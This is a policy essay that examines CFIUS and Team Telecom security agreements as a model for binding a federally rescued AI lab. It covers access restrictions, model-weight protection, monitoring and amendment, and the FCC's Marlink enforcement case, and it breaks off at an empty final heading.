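# CFIUS and Team Telecom security agreements as a model for binding a rescued AI lab

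## What a security agreement is, and why a rescued AI lab might be asked to sign one

The United States screens certain foreign investments, and certain telecommunications licences with foreign participation, for national security risks. When officials find a risk they could accept under certain conditions, they may approve the deal or licence if the company signs a mitigation agreement, a binding commitment to the government to reduce that risk. The company may promise to keep certain people away from its networks, employ a government-approved security officer, pay for outside audits, and accept penalties for violations. Two interagency committees handle these agreements, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) and a committee known as Team Telecom.

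A leading American AI lab might one day need something from Washington too: a rescue, meaning federal money or credit to keep it operating after it ran out of money. The lab would hold technology that foreign states want, and the government would be in a position to ask for promises in return. The same kind of agreement might be able to bind the lab. No finished proposal to do this appears to have been published, so the arguments for and against it have to come from how the existing agreements work and from the labs' situation.

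### The two committees

An executive order created CFIUS in 1975, and the committee now works under section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it. CFIUS lists its other members as the heads of the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the US Trade Representative, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. CFIUS can review only "covered transactions", which must involve a foreign party. The simplest example is a foreign company buying an American one. Since a 2018 statute, some minority stakes in businesses with sensitive technology or data also count. Companies mostly file voluntarily, though CFIUS can open a review of a deal that nobody reported. It has 45 days for a review and 45 more if it investigates. It can clear the deal, clear it with a mitigation agreement, or send it to the President,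 who has 15 days to decide and can block it.

Team Telecom is the informal name of a committee that examines foreign involvement in American telecom companies and advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses telecom carriers. According to the Department of Justice's *The Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation*, federal agencies did this work informally for more than twenty years until an executive order of April 2020 gave the group a formal structure. The Attorney General chairs it, and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are members. According to the Department of Justice's *Team Telecom* page, the committee can advise that a licence raises no concern, that the FCC should grant it on conditions, or that the FCC should deny or revoke it. The conditions are often set out in a letter of agreement, and the FCC makes compliance with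 the letter a condition of the licence. Under the 2020 order, which GovInfo publishes, the committee may also recommend adding conditions to an existing licence.

Most of what a mitigation agreement sets up is administrative. CFIUS may use one only to address a risk that arises from the covered transaction, and only after three legal findings about whether the measures are necessary and workable. Treasury and at least one other department then act as monitoring agencies, which check that the company keeps its promises. The company usually appoints a security officer to run compliance, and it may have to accept a third-party monitor, an independent firm that reports on compliance to those agencies. Some promises require non-objection, meaning the company must notify the government before it acts and may go ahead only if the government does not object. Examples of 2025 terms in CFIUS's annual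 report for that year include limiting transfers of intellectual property, separating computer networks, keeping certain facilities inside the United States, and seeking non-objection before moving stored data. Much of this could go into an agreement with an AI lab with little redrafting, but other terms on the same list could not, such as limits on communication between the American business and its foreign investor.

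CFIUS used these agreements to clear only 15 of the notices filed in 2025, about 7 percent. By the count in the law firm Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), the share was about 14 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023, then fell to about 8 percent in 2024. In February 2025 the administration said it wanted to stop using open-ended agreements for investors from adversary countries, but Dechert notes that the decline began earlier and that the figures don't establish a causal link. CFIUS was still monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025, after terminating 23 during the year. A rescued lab would probably need an open-ended agreement, because there is no fixed date after which losing its models would be safe.

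### Weights, compute, and how a lab loses them

The most valuable thing an AI lab makes is a file containing its model weights, the enormous set of numbers that are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Whoever holds the file can run the model on their own machines without the lab's knowledge, and can retrain it to remove the lab's safeguards. The other scarce resource is compute, the specialised chips and data centres a lab needs to train a model and run it for customers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data-centre investment, betting that computing power will stay important.

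The difference between copied files and rented compute matters for any agreement because nobody can recall a copied file or verify that a foreign holder has deleted it. The owner gets rented compute back when the lease ends, but the tenant keeps whatever it trained there.

A lab can lose its weights to theft. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, argues that the models most worth stealing are the ones a lab has not yet released. A thief gets the model itself and can also train smaller, cheaper models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The piece offers real but modest evidence that labs are vulnerable. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and saw details of system designs, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Neither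 is a known theft of frontier weights. More worrying is the piece's claim that some experts think commercial security products cannot protect internet-connected systems against a determined state. (RAND, a research institute, grades weight protection from SL1, against amateurs, to SL5, against the top operations of the most capable states.) The piece mostly recommends helping labs, through classified threat briefings, voluntary guidelines, and a lead agency to support the industry.

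Government help is a sensible answer to theft, because the lab and the government want roughly the same thing. It does nothing about deals the lab has its own reasons to make, such as selling or licensing its weights to a foreign buyer, renting spare compute to a foreign customer, or hosting, where the lab keeps the weights and runs the model for the customer. Hosting can also increase the risk of theft if the customer wants the servers, and therefore the weights, in its own country.

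The two problems call for different promises. A lab can promise only to take precautions against theft, and it may take every one of them and still have the file stolen. A promise not to sell without permission is much easier to judge afterwards, because the lab either made the sale or did not.

### What a shortage of money does

On how a lab near insolvency would treat its weights there is no track record, only reasoning from incentives and a few neighbouring cases.

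A lab spends money on security now and benefits only if an attack would otherwise have succeeded. Part of the loss from a theft also falls on the country rather than the lab. Insolvency weakens the incentive further. A hypothetical lab with four months of cash left could gain a few weeks by leaving thirty security posts unfilled. If a foreign service then copied the weights, the shareholders would lose a company they were about to lose anyway. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. It cannot pay for the harm it might cause, so the threat of liability does not deter it. Government policy can also weaken the incentive to spend on security. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, report that in November 2026 the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents, and they read this as protection for AI developers.

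However, the weights may be a failing lab's last valuable asset, and a buyer or lender will pay less for a model that a rival already has. That should lead managers to protect the weights. This argument probably holds for thefts that would become public, but it is weaker for secret ones, which are what a capable intelligence service aims for.

The incentive to sell is easier to see, because the lab has already paid for the training and another copy of the file costs almost nothing to make. Compute, by contrast, is a large fixed cost, which a lab with too few customers can recover only by letting someone else use the chips. CoreWeave already rents AI computing to OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. In late November 2026 it had bonds trading below 75 cents on the dollar, according to NDTV Profit's *CoreWeave Kicks Off Sale Of $4.3 Billion Loan Tied To Meta*, and was borrowing against its chips to avoid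 the yields that investors otherwise demanded. CoreWeave is not a lab, and the customers named are American, but the case shows a company under credit stress renting out its chips and pledging them to lenders. A government that arrived late with a rescue might find that other creditors already had a claim on the hardware.

The rescuer might not want fewer foreign sales either. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made licences for some AI chip sales to China conditional on paying the government part of the proceeds, as Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) explains. A government that owned shares in a lab would similarly profit from the lab's exports.

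### Forms a rescue could take

The U.S. government's recent support for companies goes beyond bailouts. The second Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. None of the examples CBS News names is an AI lab. Most of the stakes were industrial policy rather than rescues, but they show the instruments available. A warrant, in the table below, is a right to buy shares later at a set price. The source for the loan in the last row is a ProPublica investigation, republished as Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Tied to Donald Trump Jr*.

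| Form | Example | What the government gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share purchase | Intel, 2025, up to $8.9 billion | About 10 percent of the company |
| Golden share | US Steel, 2025 | A veto over some corporate decisions |
| Preferred shares plus warrant | MP Materials, 2025, $400 million | Convertible stock and a ten-year warrant |
| Relief on an existing loan | Lithium Americas, 2025 | Warrants for 5 percent of the company |
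| New loan | Hadrian Automation, $15 billion, under consideration in November 2026 | Repayment, perhaps out of the government's own later orders |

The government can also offer a loan guarantee or make an advance purchase. Under a loan guarantee, a private bank lends the money and the government promises to repay it if the borrower cannot, so the public cost stays hidden until the borrower defaults. In an advance purchase, the government pays now for services it will use later, which for a lab might mean several years of access to its models.

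Government funding does not automatically bring control. UA.News' *Trump considers US government stake in Nvidia* describes the Intel stake as passive, and Washington paid for it with $8.9 billion of funding that it had already granted but not yet paid out. The US Steel veto is much closer to what a security agreement would need. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer borrow a distinction from the law professor Cheryl Block between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competitors. A covert bailout might keep a lab in business just as well, but it gives the government no document in which to write security terms. From here on, "rescue" therefore means only an overt bailout.

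### Whether it has happened

As of early December 2026, no American frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) has received a federal rescue, and there is no public sign that any has asked for one.

The nearest thing to a request came a year earlier. *OpenAI Seeks $1T in US Loan Guarantees* (White, 2025) reported that OpenAI had asked for federal guarantees to back a trillion-dollar expansion. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote publicly that week that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Even by White's account, the guarantees would have funded growth rather than rescued a company that could not pay its bills.

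OpenAI's backing has since come from Nvidia, one of its suppliers. In July 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described negotiations between the two companies over a campus in Ohio. In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantees on nine buildings, capped at $105 billion in total, according to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), a personal newsletter based on securities filings. By mid-November, Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees.

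Federal ownership of AI labs has also been under discussion. OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 percent stake in July, and according to Mint, Altman wanted other labs to put similar stakes into a public fund so that Americans could share in the gains. This would be nearly the opposite of a rescue, since the labs would be giving to the public. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) describes a TIME interview, published on 1 October, in which Trump said he would not nationalise the labs but might take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in that company. By December, White House officials were saying that Trump looks for returns to taxpayers from companies seeking government support, according to NDTV Profit's *'Should Take Seriously'*, though they were discussing Nvidia.

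Anthropic went public in November, and its shares lost more than 20 percent within about a day. Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* quotes the head of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, warning that the industry could soon seek taxpayer money. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reported that in late October two senior House Democrats already had a draft resolution that would have Congress refuse any such request. The worry extends to the right. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* cites International Monetary Fund figures on fourteen deals in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another, with about $650 billion of debt among them. If one of those companies failed, the damage would spread to the rest, which is the usual argument for a bailout. A rescue is therefore conceivable but would be politically contested,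 and security terms might help make it defensible.

### Taking away the foreign investor

An American lab that takes American public money is not a party to a covered transaction, so CFIUS would have no authority over the rescue. Team Telecom would have no licence to attach conditions to. If a foreign fund bought shares alongside the government, CFIUS could review that purchase, but only for risks that arise from it. Those risks would not obviously include hacking by some other state.

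The government's leverage would also differ. A foreign buyer signs because it wants the deal, and a material breach can reopen the case afterwards. A failing lab would sign because it wants the money, so once it has been paid, the government would need another way to hold it to the agreement. Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, and the accord that technology companies signed at the White House that September is also voluntary.

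Applying a mitigation agreement to a rescued lab requires knowing which parts would still work without a foreign investor. This matters especially for the obligations to protect weights from theft and to limit sales of weights or compute to foreign buyers. A rule about which employees may open a given server would probably work whoever owns the company, but a rule that keeps the investor's representatives out of the building would have no one to exclude. Other parts are harder to sort. An approved security officer is supposed to put the national interest ahead of the owner's, and after a rescue the government may be one of the owners. If the lab depends on federal money, the government may end up paying the lab's fines to itself.

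## How an agreement is imposed, changed and ended

A CFIUS mitigation agreement begins with an ordinary business deal. Suppose a foreign cloud company wants to buy an American firm that owns data centres and rents chips to AI developers. Both companies expect the government to take an interest, so they file with CFIUS before closing.

The parties to a deal can file either a declaration, a short form that CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a notice, a full filing that starts the 45-day review. In 2025 CFIUS cleared 92 of the 140 declarations it assessed and asked for a notice in 36 cases. A deal that would give a foreign company control of AI servers would probably go straight to a notice. The chief executive or a designee must certify that the filing is accurate and complete, and a material misstatement is one of the few grounds on which CFIUS can reopen a finished case.

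### From filing to signature

The Treasury Secretary designates a lead agency, and the committee analyses the risk under section 721's three headings: threat, vulnerabilities and consequences. In the invented deal, the threat might be that the buyer's home government could order the buyer to hand over data. The vulnerability would be that the buyer's engineers could log in to servers holding AI developers' model weights, and the consequence would be a foreign intelligence service running those models. A 2022 executive order also directs CFIUS to consider whether a deal involves technologies fundamental to American technological leadership, including artificial intelligence.

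Executive Order 11858, the amended 1975 order reprinted by the legal reference site Counsel Stack, still governs CFIUS's internal procedure. It requires an agency that wants security terms to first give the committee a written statement of the risk and of the measures it considers reasonably necessary. The lead agency may negotiate those measures with the companies only after the committee approves them. If members disagree about what to do, section 721 requires those who favour an alternative to justify it in writing. The departments therefore have most of their argument before negotiations with the company begin. Officials negotiating an AI lab's rescue over a weekend could easily skip that step, and the company might then find one department willing to give up what another needed.

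Under the order, a mitigation measure may not require a company to state that it will comply with existing law, except in extraordinary circumstances. An agreement with a lab therefore could not merely repeat the export control rules, and its limits on foreign sales would have to go further.

Negotiations can use up much of the time available. A November 2024 Treasury rule lets CFIUS set deadlines in mitigation talks, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

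### The three findings

Before it can use its mitigation powers at all, CFIUS must determine that:

- other laws do not provide adequate authority to address the risk;
- the mitigation measures will resolve the risk;
- the measures are reasonably calculated to be effective, to let the company comply in a way the government can verify, and to allow effective monitoring and enforcement.

CFIUS is a last resort because it can act only on risks that other laws don't adequately address. If export controls already stop the buyer from getting a piece of technology, CFIUS has no reason to write an agreement about it. The President must meet a similar test under Section 721 before blocking a deal.

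The verification requirement affects how officials write the terms. An auditor can check a promise that nobody employed by the parent company has an account on certain servers by comparing the list of accounts with the parent's staff list. It is close to impossible to check a promise that the parent "will not influence" its American subsidiary's research.

The requirement that an agreement resolve the risk is the hardest to apply to a lab. The Cipher Brief reported that some experts doubt commercial security products can protect an internet-connected system from a determined state. If officials took the word "resolve" literally, they might be unable to sign any agreement about the theft of weights. That is tolerable when the risk comes from a foreign purchase, because blocking the purchase removes the risk. But refusing to rescue a lab would leave the weights with a company that was running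 out of money. For a rescue, it therefore makes more sense to compare the lab under an agreement with the lab without the money, and a standard based on that comparison would have to be weaker than the one CFIUS uses.

### Why companies sign

Companies sign because the President can stop the deal. To do so, he must find that there is credible evidence the foreign buyer might act in a way that threatens national security, and that other laws (apart from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute) are inadequate to deal with the threat. Under section 721, as published by GovInfo, courts may not review his action or these findings. He can also direct the Attorney General to ask a court to order a sale, so closing the deal quickly offers no protection. Dechert notes that both deals subject to presidential orders in 2025 had already closed. A&O Shearman's *CFIUS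 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the government's report, cites a July 2025 order that unwound an acquisition made in 2020.

In return for signing, a company and the other parties to the transaction get a "safe harbor" once CFIUS concludes action. Neither the committee nor the President will review the transaction again unless there was a material misstatement or the company materially violates its agreement. This assurance is valuable to a buyer spending billions of dollars.

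In 2025, CFIUS adopted a mitigation agreement for a deal the President had blocked earlier that year. The parties had first filed in 2024, and CFIUS reviewed the deal again after the block. CFIUS does not name the companies, but the description fits Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel. The security terms for that purchase included government veto rights over significant corporate decisions, according to *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy* (Heifetz and Grotto, 2025).

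Companies may abandon a deal rather than accept the terms CFIUS proposes. In 2025 they withdrew 61 of the year's 207 notices, 58 of them after the investigation had begun. In most cases the committee had told them that the deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider its terms. Refiling restarts the review period, and they did so in 51 cases. They abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons. In the remaining seven, either CFIUS could not identify measures that would resolve the risk or the companies refused the measures it proposed. CFIUS does not report those two groups separately, so outsiders cannot tell how often companies refused its terms.

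CFIUS adopted mitigation measures or conditions for 25 notices in 2025, but only 15 of these were agreements that allowed a deal to go ahead:

| Measure | Notices |
| --- | --- |
| Mitigation agreement, after which CFIUS cleared the deal | 15 |
| Mitigation agreement on risks left over from an abandoned deal | 2 |
| Conditions in a Treasury letter while the parties abandoned a deal | 5 |
| Interim measures that CFIUS imposed during its review | 2 |
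| Interim measures that CFIUS and the parties negotiated | 1 |

When a deal has already closed, CFIUS can impose temporary terms that last until it finishes its review. It rarely does so, but these interim measures are relevant to a rescue because a full agreement takes time. The median case that went to investigation in 2025 took 91 days, excluding government shutdowns that paused the legal deadlines for more than 120 days in total. A foreign investor can usually wait for a shutdown to end, but a lab that cannot make its next payroll would need money before a full agreement was ready. The government might therefore copy the interim approach by attaching a few simple prohibitions to the first payment and withholding the rest until the lab signed a complete agreement.

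### Monitoring, amendment and termination

After an agreement is signed, the monitoring agencies oversee it. Treasury has been one of them in every case since 2019. Before choosing another agency, the Treasury Secretary must consider whether that agency thinks it has adequate resources to monitor the agreement. In 2025, seven agencies signed the 15 agreements that led to clearance.

Section 721 also requires a compliance plan for each agreement. The plan must name the agency with primary responsibility and explain how it will monitor the company, how often it will conduct reviews, whether an independent firm will help, and what will happen if the company does not cooperate. According to CFIUS, every active agreement that took effect in 2025 has such a plan. The plans hold both the government and the company to a schedule, and a rescue agreement could easily include one.

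The lead agency can modify an agreement, but it must report material modifications to the committee and ensure that the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and other interested agencies learn of them. CFIUS materially modified four agreements and conditions in 2025, fewer than 2 percent of those in force at some point during the year.

Some agreements expire on their own terms, and the committee can terminate the others at its sole discretion. Until then, they bind successors and assigns, so a company cannot escape its promises by selling the business. CFIUS terminated 23 agreements in 2025. At that rate, ending all the existing agreements would take about ten years, even if CFIUS signed no new ones. CFIUS does not publish its reasons for terminations. Some probably happened because a foreign investor sold its stake, which reduces the original risk but does not show whether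 the terms worked.

Section 721 requires the Treasury Secretary and the head of the lead agency to review agreements periodically, and to end, phase out or amend them when a threat "no longer requires mitigation". The provision contains no matching requirement to tighten an agreement when a threat grows. The safe harbor makes tightening harder, because CFIUS loses its main leverage once it clears a deal, and a company that has kept its promises has little reason to accept stricter ones. The power to "modify" might cover changes the company opposes, but the wording is unclear. Any right to demand more later is much more secure if it is in the original agreement.

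### The Team Telecom route

Team Telecom's agreements take effect through the FCC's licensing decisions. According to *FCC Enforcement Monitor*, a newsletter from the law firm Pillsbury, Team Telecom first settles the terms with the company, then tells the FCC that it does not object, provided that the approval depends on continuing compliance with the agreement. The FCC then makes its own decision, though it tends to defer to Team Telecom on foreign involvement.

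Compliance is a condition of the licence, so the FCC can act on a breach under its own powers. It has done so with a financial penalty at least once, against a satellite company that had let foreign employees into its systems without notifying the Justice Department.

A telecom licence suits a changing technology better than a CFIUS clearance does. The government grants a clearance once, before it knows how the business will develop, but a telecom company needs its licence for as long as it operates. Team Telecom can recommend new conditions on an existing licence even if the company has done nothing wrong. The closest equivalent in a rescue would be to pay the money in instalments, with a security review before each one, but the government would lose this leverage after the last instalment.

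### Has the America First policy changed anything?

On 21 February 2025 the White House issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum in which it promised to welcome investment from allies and be tougher on adversaries. It also criticised open-ended mitigation agreements. According to the text quoted by A&O Shearman, agreements should consist of "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time". A company might, for example, sell a sensitive subsidiary within six months and then have no further obligations, whereas a more familiar agreement would require it to keep a security officer and pay for audits every year.

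The policy's scope is less clear. Dechert places the goal of ending the use of open-ended agreements in section 2(g) and ties it to investors from adversary countries. A&O Shearman describes the same goal without that limit. On Dechert's reading, an investor from an allied country could still face permanent obligations.

The evidence for a change in practice is thin. Dechert counts 41 clearances with mitigation in 2022, 16 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, so nearly all of the drop came before the policy existed. The broader total, which includes interim measures and abandoned deals, was 25 in both 2024 and 2025. A&O Shearman reports that terminations fell from 25 to 23, when they should have risen if officials had set out to clear away old open-ended agreements. CFIUS's examples of 2025 terms still include security officers, annual reports and independent audits, the kind of continuing obligation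 the policy criticises.

These figures do not directly measure what the policy set out to change. The share of new agreements with an end date would, but CFIUS does not publish it, and the agreements are mostly confidential. Many of the 2025 cases also began before officials had time to absorb the memorandum, and the shutdown delayed others. A&O Shearman expects the share of cases with mitigation to rise in 2026 because parties withdrew 29 percent of notices in 2025, up from 23 percent the year before, and many of those cases were still in progress.

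In October 2025, eight months after the memorandum, Heifetz and Grotto recommended that CFIUS propose no mitigation measure unless the deputy secretaries of the lead agencies agree that it is necessary and narrowly tailored. Heifetz practises CFIUS law and the two consulted dozens of other practitioners, so their paper mostly reflects the companies' view. Still, their recommendation suggests that the policy had not yet solved the problem.

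A lab agreement would fit the policy badly because the duty to guard the weights has no end date, although some useful promises do, such as moving the weights out of a poorly protected data centre. One possible compromise is to let the duties expire model by model. The lab's obligations for a model could lapse once anyone can freely download an equally capable one, while new models would come under the agreement as the lab trained them. The company would then have a realistic prospect of relief for each model, even though the agreement itself continued.

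### When the technology changes faster than the agreement

The low number of amendments could mean that changing an agreement is slow and difficult, but CFIUS does not publish how long amendments take. The count also covers only material modifications. Many of the businesses involved may change little from year to year, or the agreements may be flexible enough that nobody needs to reopen them.

An AI lab would put much more strain on the terms of its agreement. In another invented example, a lab signs an agreement in March that names two models and one data centre and allows 40 employees to reach the weights. By December the lab has trained a more capable successor in a rented building in another state, and software agents that need access to the weights do much of its engineering work. The old models are still well protected, but the agreement does not mention the new one, and its limit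 on the number of employees does not obviously cover software. The lab has kept every promise, so the government has no breach to act on.

The drafters could avoid some of this by describing what the agreement covers instead of naming it. It could apply to any model the lab trains above a certain amount of compute, wherever the lab stores it. That threshold can also go out of date, particularly if developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute, but it would have covered the new model in the example.

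Existing agreements use a second technique, fixing the procedure and leaving the details open. When CFIUS requires non-objection before a company moves its stored data, the parties don't have to amend the agreement every time the company opens a new site. A lab agreement could treat the security plan the same way, with the lab revising it before each major training run and the new version taking effect only if the monitoring agency did not object. This shifts much of the bargaining from the signing to the years that follow, and from senior officials to agency staff. It works only if those staff understand the technology well enough to know when to object and can answer quickly. The Team Telecom agreement in the satellite case required 30 days' notice before a foreign employee could get access. A 30-day wait would seriously disrupt a lab that changed its systems every week, and would give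 it a strong incentive to argue that each change was too small to report.

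## Restrictions on who can reach systems, data and technology

The satellite company's 30-day wait is an access term, a promise about who or what may reach a company's buildings, computers, data or know-how. Ten of the seventeen examples CFIUS published of 2025 mitigation terms are access terms. They have the most obvious use at an AI lab, because anyone who reaches a file of model weights can copy it.

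### What the terms restrict

CFIUS lists the terms in this table and describes each in a line or two. The other two columns are inferences about what each term guards against and how an auditor could check compliance.

| Term | Risk | Evidence of compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only authorised people may reach certain technology, systems, facilities or projects | Staff with no need for access | Approved list compared with door and login records |
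| Separate computer networks | The parent company's staff crossing into the subsidiary's systems | Network diagrams and connection tests |
| Certain facilities, equipment and operations only in the United States | A foreign government ordering a handover | Site inspections and inventories |
| Non-objection before data storage moves | Data moving to a weaker or foreign site | Notices compared with actual storage locations |
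| Certain categories of people barred from certain posts | Divided loyalties in key jobs | Personnel records |
| Approval before foreign nationals visit | Visitors seeing or copying technology | Visitor logs |
| Review of outside contracts before access, and authorised vendors only | A supplier as a back door | Contract approvals compared with suppliers' accounts |
| Limits on communications with the investor | Informal sharing of know-how | Meeting and email records |
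| Limits on transferring intellectual property, trade secrets or technical information | Loss of the technology itself | Licences and file-transfer records |

A limit on sharing technical information is especially hard to check, because an employee can explain a manufacturing method over dinner and leave no record. That is probably why the list also contains rules on visits and on talks with the investor. An auditor can check whether anyone approved a visit, even without knowing what the visitor learned.

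The terms also depend on one another. Separate networks don't keep out a parent company's staff who have accounts on the subsidiary's network, and a list of authorised employees does little to limit access if a software supplier can log in without being on it.

Who gives approval affects how much the terms slow a company down. In CFIUS's example, a security officer, a third-party monitor or the government may approve foreign visitors. An officer inside the company might answer the same day. Two Houston companies, Marcatel and Marlink, promised in letters to the Justice Department to send it the names of foreign staff, with waits of 30 to 60 days.

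### How a letter defines access

Team Telecom's agreements are easier to study because the government often files them publicly with the FCC. Marcatel Telecommunications applied for a licence for international services in August 2016 and signed its letter in March 2021 to get it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, attached the text to its *Petition to Adopt Conditions to Authorization and License*, which it filed that month on Team Telecom's behalf.

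In the letter, "access" means entering a location, or obtaining, reading, copying, editing, diverting, releasing, altering or otherwise viewing data or a system in any form, including through networks and cloud platforms. The parties also agreed that the word should be "construed broadly to include rather than exclude considered conduct". The definition covers someone who walks into a server room and someone who logs in from another country. It also seems to cover someone who only looks at customer records on a shared screen during a video call, although no login record would show it.

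Separate definitions cover contractors and offshore work. A "managed network service provider" is any third party with access to the main equipment, customer records or domestic communications for jobs such as maintenance, customer support or cloud services. Work counts as "offshore" when the people doing it are outside US territory, even if they are Marcatel's own employees.

The definition still has gaps because it lists what a person does but leaves out what a person could do. An employee who has a working password but has never used it may not count as having had access, even though a thief who stole the password could get in at once. A safer definition would cover both actual and potential access.

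The word "foreign" is even less clear. It means "non-United States, or its territories", but the letter does not define a foreign person, so it is unclear whether a permanent resident with another country's passport needs approval. An AI lab that employed many such people would need an answer before it signed.

Restrictions can also be too broad. The letter's "principal equipment" includes the hardware, software, operating systems, applications and protocols that support core services, and Marcatel must give 30 days' notice before modifying any of it. Read literally, this applies to an update that fixes a security flaw. The company could delay urgent repairs for a month, leaving it less secure. Or it could agree informally with officials that small changes don't count, but then the written term would no longer define what the company must report.

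### Screening, notice and the log

An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose Marcatel wants a support firm in Manila to correct billing errors for its American customers, and one of the firm's technicians will log in to a server in Houston and open customer records. Under the letter, Marcatel must:

1. notify the Justice Department at least 30 days before it starts using the firm, which gives the department 30 days to object;
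2. screen the technician through a background investigation, a criminal records check or something similar, using a procedure it has already submitted to the department;
3. get written consent from the department or a US court before the technician, as a foreign person, sees any customer records, with up to 60 days for the department to respond;
4. require the firm to report any loss of records within 48 hours of discovering it;
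5. keep system logs under a security plan, and include the technician in a yearly list of everyone with access to customer records.

The waiting periods could run at the same time, so the technician might start after about two months. The technician needs consent, so if officials didn't reply, the technician would get no access. The firm needs only for officials not to object. The letter makes it a breach to go against a "timely" objection, which suggests that Marcatel could go ahead after 30 days of silence. If the department were short of staff, a consent rule would cause delays, while a non-objection rule would let people through unchecked.

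The letter is less exact about proof of compliance. It requires the security plan to address how Marcatel keeps its system logs but sets no minimum period for keeping them. The yearly list shows who is supposed to have access, so to find a breach, an auditor would have to compare the department's approvals with the accounts that exist, then check the logs to see who used them. CFIUS expects companies under its own agreements to keep controls "operational and measurable", and this comparison is a reasonable test of both.

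How often someone makes the comparison also matters. The agreement for the merger of SES and Intelsat, two satellite operators, requires physical and cybersecurity plans but lets the agencies order compliance audits at most once a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SES-Intelsat Deal Clears Foreign Review*. An unapproved account could stay open for most of the year between audits.

The Marcatel letter does better than the CFIUS statute at giving officials a way to tighten the terms later. Marcatel has agreed to resolve any inadequacy the Justice Department finds in the terms and to defer to the department on what needs to change. If the department still has concerns, it can recommend that the FCC revoke the licence.

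### Marlink

Marlink is a satellite company that serves customers at sea and on land. In 2021 the investment firm Apax Partners, which controlled Marlink, asked the FCC for permission to transfer control to a Luxembourg-based holding company now called Venga Topco. Team Telecom did not object, provided that Marlink complied with a letter of agreement dated 5 May 2022. The FCC approved the transfer on that condition later that month.

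The fullest public account of what followed is the FCC's *In the Matter of Marlink, Inc* (2026), an order with a consent decree (a settlement) in which Marlink admitted the facts. Paragraph 7 of the letter required the company to notify the Justice Department of foreign employees at least 30 days before giving them access to US customer records, domestic communications or the infrastructure behind them.

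On 22 May 2024 Marlink sent the department a notice of this kind about several employees. The department reviewed the request and concluded that some foreign employees already had access and that Marlink had not given timely notice. It also alleged that Marlink had failed to report this afterwards. Team Telecom cannot punish a breach itself, so in May 2025 the department referred the matter to the FCC.

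FCC investigators found 303 foreign employees with access to customer records, infrastructure or both. Marlink had not submitted 186 of them, about 61 percent, to the department before giving them access. The FCC blamed "an inadequate manual screening procedure". Marlink submitted the missing names only after the FCC's investigation began, more than eleven months after the notice that started the case. The department then approved all 186.

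Marlink agreed to pay $175,000, or about $940 for each of the 186 employees it had failed to submit. If each had waited 30 days, the company would have lost 5,580 employee-days of access, so it paid about $31 for each day of waiting it avoided. That is low enough that a company could choose to pay rather than wait, though no published evidence suggests that Marlink made this calculation, and the FCC's explanation points to carelessness. Marlink also risked losing its authorisation, which the FCC had warned in 2022 could follow a breach.

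The three-year settlement adds to the duties in the original letter. Marlink must appoint a senior manager as compliance officer, check every new employee against the letter's terms, keep track of its notices and train the relevant staff every year. It must report any new breach within 30 days of discovering it. The compliance officer must certify the company's efforts under penalty of perjury in four reports.

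Morgan Lewis' *First-of-Its-Kind Enforcement Action Portends FCC's Expanded National Security Role* (2026) describes the breach as procedural, with no substantive harm to national security, and concludes that companies must still meet administrative deadlines. The later approvals support that reading, but advance screening is meant to stop the wrong person before they get in. If one of the 186 had been working for a foreign intelligence service, the department would have found out only after that person had had time to copy the records.

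Accounts of the case disagree about what Marlink had promised. The FCC (2026) said in its press release that the company had needed "prior approval", and Morgan Lewis describes a duty to request approval. The part of the letter quoted in the order requires only notice, though Morgan Lewis's summary of the terms suggests that the full agreement may also have given the department a right to object. A company that only had to give notice could plan around the notice period, whereas one that needed approval would have to wait for an answer.

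The Marlink case appears to be the first to rest entirely on the promises in a Team Telecom letter. The press release also calls it the first enforcement of a Team Telecom agreement, but Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, points to a 2024 FCC action against affiliates of the telecom company Liberty Latin America. That action involved a Team Telecom letter as well as rules on reporting data breaches, and it ended in a civil penalty.

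Marlink's own notice led to the investigation. Morgan Lewis advises companies to check their controls before they send such notices, since officials may use them to look for other failures. Two of the lawyers who wrote that advice formerly ran the Justice Department section that handles Team Telecom cases, so they know how officials read these filings, though their firm also sells compliance advice. A careless company has a reason to send no notices, since silence might have kept Marlink's problem hidden for longer. An agreement can reduce that incentive by giving officials another way to find unapproved accounts, such as direct access to the list of users.

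### Why access terms fail

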